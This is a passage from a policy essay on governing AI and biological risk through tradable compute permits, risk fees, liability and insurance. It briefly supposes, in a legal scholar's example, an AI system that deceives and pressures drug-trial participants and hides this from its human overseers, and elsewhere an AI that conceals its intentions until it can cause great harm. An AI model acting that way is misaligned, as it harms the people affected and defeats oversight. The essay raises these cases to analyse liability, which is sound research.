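| Nonlinear harm | Yes, microbes can multiply | Yes, stocks can collapse | Yes, a meltdown is far worse than a small leak | Little within a single year |
| Contested size of the danger | Yes, by a factor of billions | Yes, when stock surveys disagree | Yes, for the worst accidents | Yes, for the damage per tonne |
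| Hard to measure | Yes, especially growth on Mars | The stock is, the catch is not | Yes, until an accident happens | No |
| What the rules limited or charged for | Probability, later spores | Tonnes landed | Damage after an accident | Tonnes emitted |
| Tradable in practice | No | Yes, in many catch-share systems | No | Yes |

Firms traded permits only for fish, carbon and sulphur dioxide, where each permit stood for a tonne that an inspector could check. Governments had to revise the total allowed as they learned more, and buyers and sellers could agree on a price without agreeing about the danger.

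COSPAR had an agreed total risk and a share for each country, the first two things a market in risk would need. But countries had no way to verify each other's risk, and scientists could not agree on the number used to convert a share of the risk budget into a limit on microbes. COSPAR solved neither problem and replaced the allowances with cleaning standards. Each mission has to meet these standards itself and cannot buy compliance from anyone else.

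## How would a tradable cap on AI computing power work, and where could it fail?

Most proposals for a tradable cap on AI limit compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Compute is a proxy for risk, much like the spores COSPAR came to count instead of probabilities, and it is used because nobody can measure the chance that a system causes a disaster.

Compute is fairly easy to count. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), points out that cloud companies already record and bill each customer's use by the chip-hour. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them.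 A government that controls those factories can count chips before they reach a buyer.

Equal amounts of compute can carry very different risks, since the same chips can train a model that forecasts the weather or one that helps design viruses. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and tries to correct for this with risk weights.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's proposal has six steps:

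1. The regulator decides which training runs need permits, based on how much compute they use and other signs of what the model will be able to do.
2. She caps the total compute that these runs may use over a set period.
3. Developers buy permits at auction, each covering a certain amount of compute.
4. Independent evaluators assess the developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings determine a multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits a run needs.
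5. Developers trade permits with one another.
6. Auditors check runs at random, and violators face escalating penalties.

Christoph gives no figures for the cap, the threshold or the multipliers. Suppose, for illustration, that each permit covers 10²⁴ computing operations and costs $10 million. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need 50 permits with a multiplier of 1, 100 with a multiplier of 2, and 40 with a multiplier of 0.8. A developer that improved its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier from 2 to 0.8 would save $600 million on permits, so it would come out ahead if the improvements cost less than that. Under an unweighted cap on compute, better safeguards would not reduce the number of permits it needed.

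The multipliers also determine how much compute the cap allows. With 1,000 permits and a multiplier of 1, developers can use 10²⁷ operations in total. If evaluators halve everyone's multiplier, developers can use twice as much. Total risk then stays the same if each operation has become half as dangerous, but doubles if developers have only become better at passing evaluations, as German banks became better at reporting low risks.

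Another difficulty is that a developer needs its permits before training, but evaluators can test the finished model only afterwards. The regulator could start with the multiplier of the developer's previous model and demand more permits if the new one turned out to be more dangerous, but by then the dangerous model would already exist. Testing the model at intervals during training, and requiring permits for each stage, would reduce this problem.

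Random audits deter cheating if the expected fine is larger than the saving. If a developer can avoid buying $500 million of permits and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $5 billion. Christoph says the aim is to make compliance cheaper than evasion, not to police every run as it happens. Checking afterwards is good enough for carbon, because a firm caught one tonne over its permits can cut an extra tonne next year. It is less reassuring for AI, because a model could cause harm or be stolen before an audit.

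### Permits that limit the pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses permits for a different purpose. It is a year-by-year scenario by six researchers that illustrates a policy they call Plan A, in which the US and China agree to slow AI development so that AI far more capable than any human arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The researchers put its chance of happening at 3% to 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultancy's summary of the scenario (Hamamoto, 2026).

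In the scenario, AI systems could run factories that build more chips and robots, which could then build more factories. The participating countries agree that total production of robots and compute can grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032, the US is limited to 80 million robots and the computing power of 5 billion Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI. Companies want far more, so a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

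Most of the permit revenue goes to American adults, and Hamamoto reports that each receives $45,000 in 2032. If all 80 million robots needed a $200,000 permit that year, the government would collect $16 trillion, or about $59,000 per adult. The figures are therefore consistent, but they depend on the economy growing by about 50% in a single year. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both this growth and the idea that data-centre permits could pay for so much public spending.

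A limit of fourfold growth is loose by recent standards. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario by the same organisation, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. At that rate, a fourfold limit would have no effect, much like the EU's carbon cap when firms held too many permits. The limit matters in the scenario only because automated factories could grow faster than it allows.

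Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year. They seem to mean growth of the whole economy, but the scenario's compute also slows to about that rate. Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and give 60 billion for 2034. If the US limit for 2032 applies to its stock of compute, and the US has the 35% share described below, the world total that year is about 14 billion. Compute would then grow about 3.7-fold a year from 2029 to 2032 and about twofold a year from 2032 to 2034.

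Plan A requires the same permit for a chip used to answer customers' questions as for one used to help design a more powerful model, regardless of the risk. Regulators judge the danger separately, by requiring developers to make a detailed argument that each system is safe. The permits give them time for that work, so issuing permits doesn't require agreement on the probability of catastrophe. But the permits also give companies no reason to use their chips more safely.

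### Dividing the cap between rivals

A government that caps its own firms can hand out the permits however it likes, because firms will trade them until the most profitable users have them. Countries that fear each other may refuse to trade, since whoever holds more chips and robots may also become more powerful. In that case, the initial division of permits matters much more.

In the scenario, according to Hamamoto, the US gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and all other countries 45%, which gives the US about seven times as much per person as China. Allocating shares by population would give China about four times as much as the US. Allocating them by what each country already has would favour the US for chips and probably China for robots, which it produces in larger numbers. No formula is neutral, and each side would have a reason to hold out for the one that suited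 it. Leaving robots out of the initial deal would make it simpler, since they pose less of a problem before automated factories become common.

Countries would also have to agree on what the permitted compute may be used for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, argues that Plan A explains in detail how countries would monitor compute but hardly explains how they would make this decision. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The critic objects that international agreements are supposed to replace such bargaining with agreed procedures, and doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without those procedures.

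One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and argued that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that governments would sign. The EU took years to deal with its surplus of carbon permits, even though its members already had common institutions for making such decisions.

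### Chips outside the cap

Alexander reports an estimate by the team behind the scenario that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres. Hamamoto notes a more optimistic figure in the scenario itself, where each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Monitoring the known chips would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost at single-digit billions of dollars for the first equipment, then 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

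If the world has 280 million H100-equivalents and 1.5% are missing, a government could be hiding 4.2 million. That is more than 40% of the 10 million that AI 2027 estimated the whole world had in early 2025.

According to the paper, a secret project with this much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it could not keep up with the open projects. This is a good answer to a country worried about falling behind its rival, but it is less convincing about the danger of an accident, since a secret project could lose control of a system without being ahead of anyone. The scenario also pauses the open projects in 2035, at the level of top human experts, which would give a secret project time to catch up.

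Plan A's cap initially excludes ordinary consumer chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production seemed likely to roughly double, governments could cap these chips too or require manufacturers to redesign them so that they cannot train AI.

### If the agreement collapses

Unlike a pollution cap, after which firms can go back to polluting as they did before, a cap on the growth of compute leaves firms with all the chips they added while it was in force. Windfall Trust reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, compares this to dry tinder. Holding back better algorithms while the stock of chips grows could make AI progress far more explosive once the restrictions end.

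On Hamamoto's figures, a race that resumed in 2034 would start with about 214 times as much compute as there was when the deal began in 2029. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo acknowledges the problem and says the new data centres should be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Under his plan, the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could threaten to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy them to prevent that.

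This protection depends on leaders being willing to destroy some of their most valuable property during a crisis. A tighter limit on growth would leave less to destroy, but keeping the deal would require giving up more.

Since a deal with China could take years, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026. In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading developers use about half of their compute for research and development, and suggested cutting this to around 10%. That would reduce research compute to a fifth of its current level, but it wouldn't limit total compute. If a developer's total compute grew 2.25-fold a year, its research compute would return to its current level after two years.

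### When each operation achieves more

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose algorithms become three times more efficient each year. A developer can then do with one operation what took three the year before. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for this improvement, would keep growing under a constant cap:

| Year | Effective compute, constant cap | Effective compute, cap grows fourfold a year | Cap needed to keep effective compute at 100 |
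|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 1,200 | 33 |
| 2 | 900 | 14,400 | 11 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 172,800 | 3.7 |

A regulator could correct for steady improvement in training efficiency by lowering the cap each year. She could measure the improvement by training a small standard model and seeing how much less compute it needed to reach the same test score. This is much easier than measuring the chance of a catastrophe. But some improvements appear only at large scale, so this test would not detect them, and developers would have an incentive to keep their best methods secret.

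Cutting the cap by two thirds every year would also be hard politically. Developers would have to leave expensive chips idle or use them for something else, and would lobby for a smaller cut.

A cap also makes efficiency more valuable. If permits cost as much as the compute they cover, each operation a developer saves is worth twice as much. Some researchers have proposed cap and trade for AI to encourage this efficiency. Their scheme covers compute used to run AI systems, and lets organisations that need less of it sell their spare permits. It is meant to lower emissions and help smaller companies and academics, who cannot afford to waste compute. Better algorithms serve those aims, but they would let developers get around a cap meant to limit dangerous capabilities.

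How much this matters depends on how researchers find better algorithms. If they need large experiments, a cap on compute will slow them down. If they can make most of their discoveries with small models, it won't, and the higher price of compute might even speed them up.

A tax on compute has the same problem, and an unexpectedly good algorithm can make it worse by making each operation both more valuable and more dangerous. Stavins thought this kind of correlation between costs and damage could reverse the case for a price. With the slopes of the original market, a cap does better than a tax if the rise in danger is more than about 40% of the rise in compute's commercial value.

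This is one of the stronger arguments for capping compute rather than taxing it. But it applies only to unexpected improvements, since a regulator can plan for the ones she expects.

Another response is to restrict research. In Plan A, governments steer developers towards using more compute instead of better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a published idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes banning research that could lead to AI smarter than people at every mental task. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which would help inspectors check compliance through interviews and tips from insiders. A research ban would be far more intrusive than counting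 chips, but without one the agreement's limits on compute would gradually lose their effect.

### A limit on the total or on the largest run?

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². Their proposal has no tradable total, so nobody could buy the right to exceed the upper limit. A coalition led by the US and China could eventually lift the restrictions.

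The two kinds of limit control different things. Suppose a government issues 100 tradable permits for 10²⁴ operations each:

| Rule | Largest possible run | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tradable permits | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Limit of 10²⁴ per run | 10²⁴ | No limit |
| Both | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |

If 100 developers each start with one permit, each can train a moderately large model. If one of them buys all the permits, it can train a model with 100 times as much compute. Total compute is the same, but if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, trading has made the risk much worse.

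A cap on total computing power is better if the danger comes from many systems acting at once, or from the number of companies that might make a mistake, while a limit on each run makes more sense if a single model above some level could cause a catastrophe. Many warnings about AI describe the danger from a single model, which counts against a simple tradable cap. Christoph's multipliers could help if they rose steeply with the size of a run, making it very expensive to combine permits for a large one, but the regulator would need to know how steeply the danger rises.

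Developers can also avoid either limit by splitting a training run into smaller ones. Suppose permits are required only above 10²⁵ operations, and a developer wants to use 3 × 10²⁵. It could train a model with 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, save it, and resume training three more times, each time under a different project name. Christoph lists such splitting among the problems a permit system would face. The obvious remedy is to add up all the compute that has gone into a model, including any earlier model it was built from.

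The remedy gets harder to apply when developers train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation. The new model gains many of the older one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. If the older model's compute doesn't count, developers can use distillation to get around the cap. But if all of it counts, a student training a tiny model on a leading model's answers might need more permits than a large company.

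The treaty's lower threshold makes splitting harder, because a developer would have to divide a banned run into at least 100 pieces to avoid monitoring altogether. The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

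### Compute used after training

A cap on training compute doesn't cover the compute that developers use to run their models. Developers can make a system more capable by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies at once, both of which take more compute. If training permits became expensive, developers could train smaller models and spend more on running them.

Training a model and using it are also becoming harder to separate. In one common training method, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. Most of the chips involved are running the model rather than adjusting it, so a developer could describe much of its training as ordinary use.

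Capping all chips, as Plan A does, removes this loophole but requires governments to monitor far more activity. According to the online critique of Plan A, this would give governments technical access to almost everything people do with AI. In the scenario, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide come with a full promise not to store users' data. Another 100 million come with a weaker promise, and up to 100 billion come with none. The author who replied said the plan would still work if a much larger share were private.

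Inspectors could avoid reading users' conversations if they only had to count chips. Plan A needs closer monitoring because it also restricts what developers may do with the chips. Counting chips would not catch a developer that secretly used customer-service chips for banned research, because it would still hold the right number of permits.

### Who would end up with the permits?

Christoph says a market would allocate scarce compute to its most valuable uses. A market is more likely to do this with hundreds of buyers than with only the handful of companies that can train leading models.

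With so few buyers, a large developer could profit by keeping permits from a competitor. Suppose a new company needs 50 permits at $10 million each for a training run worth $600 million to it. The leading developer expects to lose $1 billion in profit if this company becomes a serious rival. It can bid just over $600 million for the permits and still come out ahead, even if it never uses them. Unused permits mean less training, so the risk may fall for a while, but control over the technology becomes more concentrated.

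The regulator could limit the share of permits any one developer may hold. But with only five developers and a 20% limit, they can trade only if one of them leaves permits unused, and the system becomes a set of fixed quotas. Large developers may also understate their demand for permits rather than hoard them, as in Karp's model.

The highest bidder may be the developer with the most to gain from racing. Suppose two developers each want 50 permits for a single run. The careful developer's run is worth $600 million, all from new benefits to customers. The racing developer values its run at $900 million, but $500 million of this is business it would take from rivals by releasing its model first. Society gains only $400 million from the racing developer's run, before counting the risk. Yet the racing developer can pay up to $18 million per permit, compared with $12 million for the careful one,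 so it gets the permits.

Risk weights could reverse the outcome. If evaluators gave the racing developer a multiplier of 2, it would need 100 permits and could pay only $9 million for each. Any multiplier above 1.5 would send the permits to the careful developer. But if the racing developer expected to gain $100 billion from being first, the multiplier would have to be above 167. An evaluator would need very strong evidence to justify such a number, and the developer would have a great deal of money to spend disputing it.

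A cap still limits a race better than a tax does in one respect, because it fixes the total amount of compute. Every developer that expects a large enough prize can pay a tax and expand, but under a cap their competing bids raise the price without adding to the total.

Plan A tries to reduce the reward for being first by requiring developers to publish nearly all their AI research. A company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to outbid others for permits. The drawback is that published efficiency improvements are immediately available to all developers, including anyone training a model on hidden chips.

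## How would a price on risk from AI or dangerous biology work, and where could it fail?

A government can charge for risk before any harm occurs, through a tax, a fee or a compulsory insurance premium, or it can make whoever causes the harm liable afterward. Charging in advance requires someone to estimate the risk, whereas a court deciding liability can examine an accident that has already happened. But liability deters a firm only if the firm expects to be within reach of a court and able to pay.

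### Adding the risk to the cost of a grant

In 2012, several research groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. The US government later paused funding for such experiments and commissioned a firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study their risks and benefits. The firm put numbers on the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only in words.

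Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed a way to avoid comparing a project's risks and benefits directly. An independent assessor would estimate the project's expected harm in dollars and add it to the cost of the grant. Funders already choose between projects whose benefits nobody can quantify, so they could judge scientific merit as they do now, but weigh it against the full cost to society.

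The proposal does not include a worked example of a price. Suppose an experiment costs $2 million and has a 1 in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so reviewers would treat the experiment as a $3 million project. If safer equipment costs $300,000 and halves the risk, buying it reduces the laboratory's risk charge by $500,000.

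Charging laboratories would leave less money for research, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments raise research budgets to compensate. Funders would still have an incentive to choose safer work, because an extra $1 million would buy more safe research than dangerous research. Governments already bear much of the cost of accidents, but through disaster agencies that have no control over which experiments go ahead. In 2007, poorly maintained drains at Pirbright in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

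Farquhar and colleagues compare two ways to set the price. One is to make laboratories liable for accidents even when they have not been careless, and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. But a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and bankrupt even the largest insurers, so the law would have to cap the liability. The market would also be small, so modeling the risk might cost an insurer more than it could earn.

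The other way is for a public body to estimate the expected harm and collect the charge itself. This does not depend on insurers. It can also cover deliberate misuse, because the charge is paid in advance and no one has to trace a terrorist attack back to a published paper, which a court would struggle to do. This is a large advantage, because Gryphon Scientific concluded that the risk from misuse was at least as large as the risk from accidents. However, a public body loses nothing by underestimating the risk, and researchers would press it to do so.

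*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, mentions market-share liability as a possible remedy when nobody can trace the harm to its source. Courts would divide the damages among everyone doing that kind of research, in proportion to how much they do. The paper leaves open whether the money should stay in one country, since a pandemic would cross borders.

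Farquhar and colleagues suggest ignoring recent accidents when setting the charge, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident, to avoid giving laboratories a reason to hide leaks. This protects reporting but discards some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless. The charge would then have to depend on what an inspector can see, such as the type of experiment and the equipment.

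Laboratories could also move to countries that do not charge for risk. Farquhar and colleagues think many researchers would rather stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance before publishing. Journals would have to become much stricter, since none of the 127 life-science journals in a 2012 survey reported ever having refused a paper on biosecurity grounds.

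### A fee for each AI training run

For AI, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a fee that combines a central charge with a promise of government cover. It would work as follows:

1. The law requires every developer that trains models above a certain level of effective compute to take part.
2. A government agency estimates how much harm various AI disasters would do.
3. At regular intervals, perhaps once a year, the agency asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The experts include the developers themselves.
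4. The agency uses the answers to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
5. Developers pay the fee for each training run. In return, the government covers their liability for disasters too large for private insurers.
6. The government spends the money on AI safety research and other programmes in the public interest.

Take the developer from the first section, whose project is worth $10 million to it and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If the survey produces that probability and the agency that loss, the fee is $100 million, and the developer drops the project. (If the experts disagree as much as AI researchers do, the fee depends heavily on how the agency combines their answers.)

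The US government once charged nuclear operators fees for a similar promise. Trout criticises those fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. A fee that depended only on effective compute would have the same fault. He also mentions setting fees for individual developers. This would reward safeguards, but the experts would need to know what safeguards each developer had.

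Trout recommends funding safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they find useful, and the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula favours research that helps many developers, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund. It also rewards a developer that splits its contribution and poses as several developers.

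### Paying experts to be honest

The usual way to reward a forecaster is to wait and see whether she was right. That is useless for a disaster that may never happen, so Trout turns to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. Her score for the answer is

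ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If all the experts predict that 20% will call the risk high, and 30% do, each "high" answer scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. Each "low" answer scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions tell them something about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 20% or 40% of the experts have private evidence of a high risk, with equal chances. An expert who has such evidence should think the 40% case twice as likely as the other, so she predicts that 33% will answer "high". An expert without it predicts 29%. Each therefore expects her own view to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else answers honestly, these are the scores she can expect:

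| | Answers "high" | Answers "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Has evidence of high risk | 0.054 | −0.055 |
| Has no such evidence | −0.104 | 0.010 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth. The agency converts the scores into money, and a larger payment gives experts more reason to investigate before they answer.

However, the method compares experts only with one another, so it can't detect an error they all share. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, but every expert has read the same misleading studies and believes it is 1 in 100,000. They will all honestly answer 1 in 100,000, and the fee will be a hundredth of what it should be. Bank supervisors could eventually discover that German banks had understated their risks, because some of the borrowers defaulted. Surveying the same experts again would not reveal their error.

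Published surveys cause a different problem. Once an expert knows how her colleagues answered last time, her own opinion is much less useful for predicting theirs, so she has less reason to answer honestly. Trout would therefore bar participants from polling experts shortly before the government does. But surveys such as those by AI Impacts already publish AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk, and a government could hardly ban them.

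Developers would also want to understate the risk to lower their own fees. Trout proposes paying more for honest answers, ensuring that most respondents are independent, and ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. A developer could still influence its competitors' fees. Suppose the agency averages 100 answers about one company's model. If 99 experts say 1 in 100,000 and a competitor says 1 in 1,000, the average almost doubles, and the company's fee rises from $100 million to $199 million. Using the median would prevent this, but then a lone expert with good reason to worry wouldn't affect the fee either.

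Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. He says the few existing studies are consistent with the theory, but people would have far stronger reasons to manipulate a survey that determines whether a company owes hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Is the risk too opaque to tax?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) doubts that a tax on AI risk is practical and concludes that liability suits AI better. A carbon tax works with a fairly transparent quantity, since each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate change, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects it to be hard to say in advance how much one developer's decision adds to the risk, but often possible to trace harm back to a system and its developer.

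In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, the writer Sebastian Mallaby describes Chinese cities that pay cities upstream to keep a river clean. He rightly says this is possible because AI-powered sensors can measure the pollution immediately, but no such sensor exists for catastrophic risk.

Mallaby describes an AI "trilemma" in which American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, reassure an anxious public and keep innovation going, although these aims partly conflict. He favours a federal authority, rather than a tax or liability, to test the most advanced models and block the release of dangerous ones, as regulators already do with medicines. The authority would not have to put a dollar value on the danger. But a developer whose model barely passed would pay nothing for the remaining risk, and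 would have no financial reason to reduce it further.

Liability also has a weakness, since no court can collect full damages for a catastrophe. Weil therefore wants courts to respond when an AI system causes a smaller harm by also charging for the catastrophe that might have happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

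This only partly avoids the measurement problem, because someone still has to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. A failure does provide new evidence, but a trial that went wrong in one way might provide little evidence about the chance of a disaster a hundred thousand times as costly. Two juries could also easily reach very different figures.

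Trout raises this objection too, and suspects that developers would think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He also thinks such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. US courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they hesitate to award a high multiple of the actual harm. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. He argues that state courts could relax these rules, or that legislatures could do so more quickly and with clearer warning to developers.

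The award also has to account for deployments in which nothing goes visibly wrong. An award of $2 billion matches the expected harm only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion.

### What a judgment-proof developer expects to pay

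Suppose that the developer in the earlier example owns $1 billion and that a near miss is 100 times as likely as the $10 trillion disaster, so its chance is 1 in 1,000. For near misses to make the developer bear the full expected harm of $100 million, a court would have to award $100 billion after each one. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay for its project under different rules, if insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out:

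| Rule | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Fee equal to the expected harm | $100 million |
| Liability for the disaster | $10,000 |
| Liability for the disaster, with $10 billion of compulsory insurance | $110,000 |
| Liability for near misses as well | About $1 million |
| Liability for near misses as well, with $10 billion of compulsory insurance | About $11 million |

The project is worth $10 million to the developer, so only the fee and the last rule would stop it. Insurance helps because a court can collect from the insurer what the developer cannot pay, and the developer pays for that cover in its premium. A developer worth $1 trillion would take ordinary liability far more seriously, but it would still bear only a tenth of the disaster's cost.

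Liability for a disaster that would kill everyone adds no deterrent, but charges for near misses would still work, and a fee paid in advance would discourage the project before any disaster. Trout's promise that the government will cover the loss is meaningless for extinction because, as he acknowledges, governments couldn't pay the damages either.

Courts can award near-miss damages only if near misses occur. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could do enormous harm would give them nothing to punish beforehand. Weil accepts this limit but sees no strong reason to expect that scenario. He also accepts that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer that trained its model to behave well in drug trials would avoid lawsuits without necessarily making the model safer elsewhere.

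Liability doesn't cover some harms, even when they happen and everyone survives. Suppose a company publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a leading developer then cuts corners to stay ahead and causes an accident. No court would hold the company that published the model liable. A fee could in principle include this effect, but only if the experts could estimate it.

### How much can insurers cover?

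The $10 billion policy in the table is optimistic. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones are almost uninsurable. A $30 billion payout would cover 0.3% of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster. The lead author works for an AI underwriting company and wants the market to grow, which makes this admission more believable.

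The report also finds that insurers were already exposed to AI risk they had not priced. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) was in ordinary policies that did not mention AI. Some insurers have started to exclude AI. According to the report, policies written specifically for AI agents could cover billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards.

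Insurers normally learn to price a risk by paying many small claims. According to the report, this experience quickly goes out of date with AI, because the length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. If an insurer has 1,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of a claim each year, it can expect about ten claims a year when the claims are independent. If all the claims come from the same flaw, it has no claims in most years but must pay all 1,000 customers in the same year, on average once every 100 years.

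Insurance also makes a developer less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. In his later work on regulation by insurance, Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their inspections and pricing outweigh this effect. He expects a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits to do poorly. He prefers a narrow requirement that covers catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring through its own subsidiary, because no outsider would then have a reason to check its work.

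Shared liability is another way to raise more money. If one developer could not pay for a disaster, the rest of the industry would cover what remained. Ten developers with $1 billion each could together pay $10 billion, and each would have a reason to watch the others. US nuclear operators already share costs this way, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the operators do not have to set the money aside in advance. This would be a serious weakness in a scheme for AI developers, because a disaster caused by one of them would probably damage the finances of all of them just when they had to pay.

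Catastrophe bonds avoid that weakness. Investors put up the money at the start, and it stays in a trust. They earn a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to pay claims. On a $1 billion bond with a 1% yearly chance of total loss, investors would want at least $10 million a year on top of ordinary interest. If the developer pays this interest, the bond works like a fee on the developer's risk.

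Bond prices could in principle show what investors think the risk is, but investors know far less about a developer's models than the developer does. Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds cannot replace inspections and audits. The cover is also expensive because investors must put up the whole amount, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. Bond prices would also leave out the risk of extinction, because investors would not demand extra interest for losing money in an event they expected to kill everyone.

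For losses beyond all this, the report suggests a government backstop like the one for nuclear power. Weil disagrees. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so limiting its owner's liability does less damage. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear as much of the remaining risk as possible. A backstop would be easier to defend if developers paid a risk-based fee for it, as Trout proposed in 2024. The US terrorism insurance programme charges no such fee, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the programme has made insured parties less careful.

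### When does expensive compute make developers safer?

A government that cannot measure risk could tax compute instead. Developers would then buy less compute, including some they might have used to make their systems safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race to build a new AI system and split their compute between performance and safety. In the model, a developer with twice its rival's performance is twice as likely to win. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and everyone bears a loss.

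A developer that spends X units of compute on performance reaches a level of

P = BXᵝ.

If it spends Y units on safety, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

S = AYᵅ/Pᶿ.

Odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of safety. A and B are constants, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

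Suppose a tax leads developers to cut both kinds of spending to a fraction c of what they were. Less safety work multiplies the odds by cᵅ, which lowers them. Lower performance divides them by c raised to the power θβ, which raises them. Whether safety improves depends on which effect is larger. With identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

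θ > α/β.

If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. This is what happens to a developer that starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and cuts both kinds of spending to a quarter:

| θ | Chance of avoiding a disaster after the cut |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.4% |
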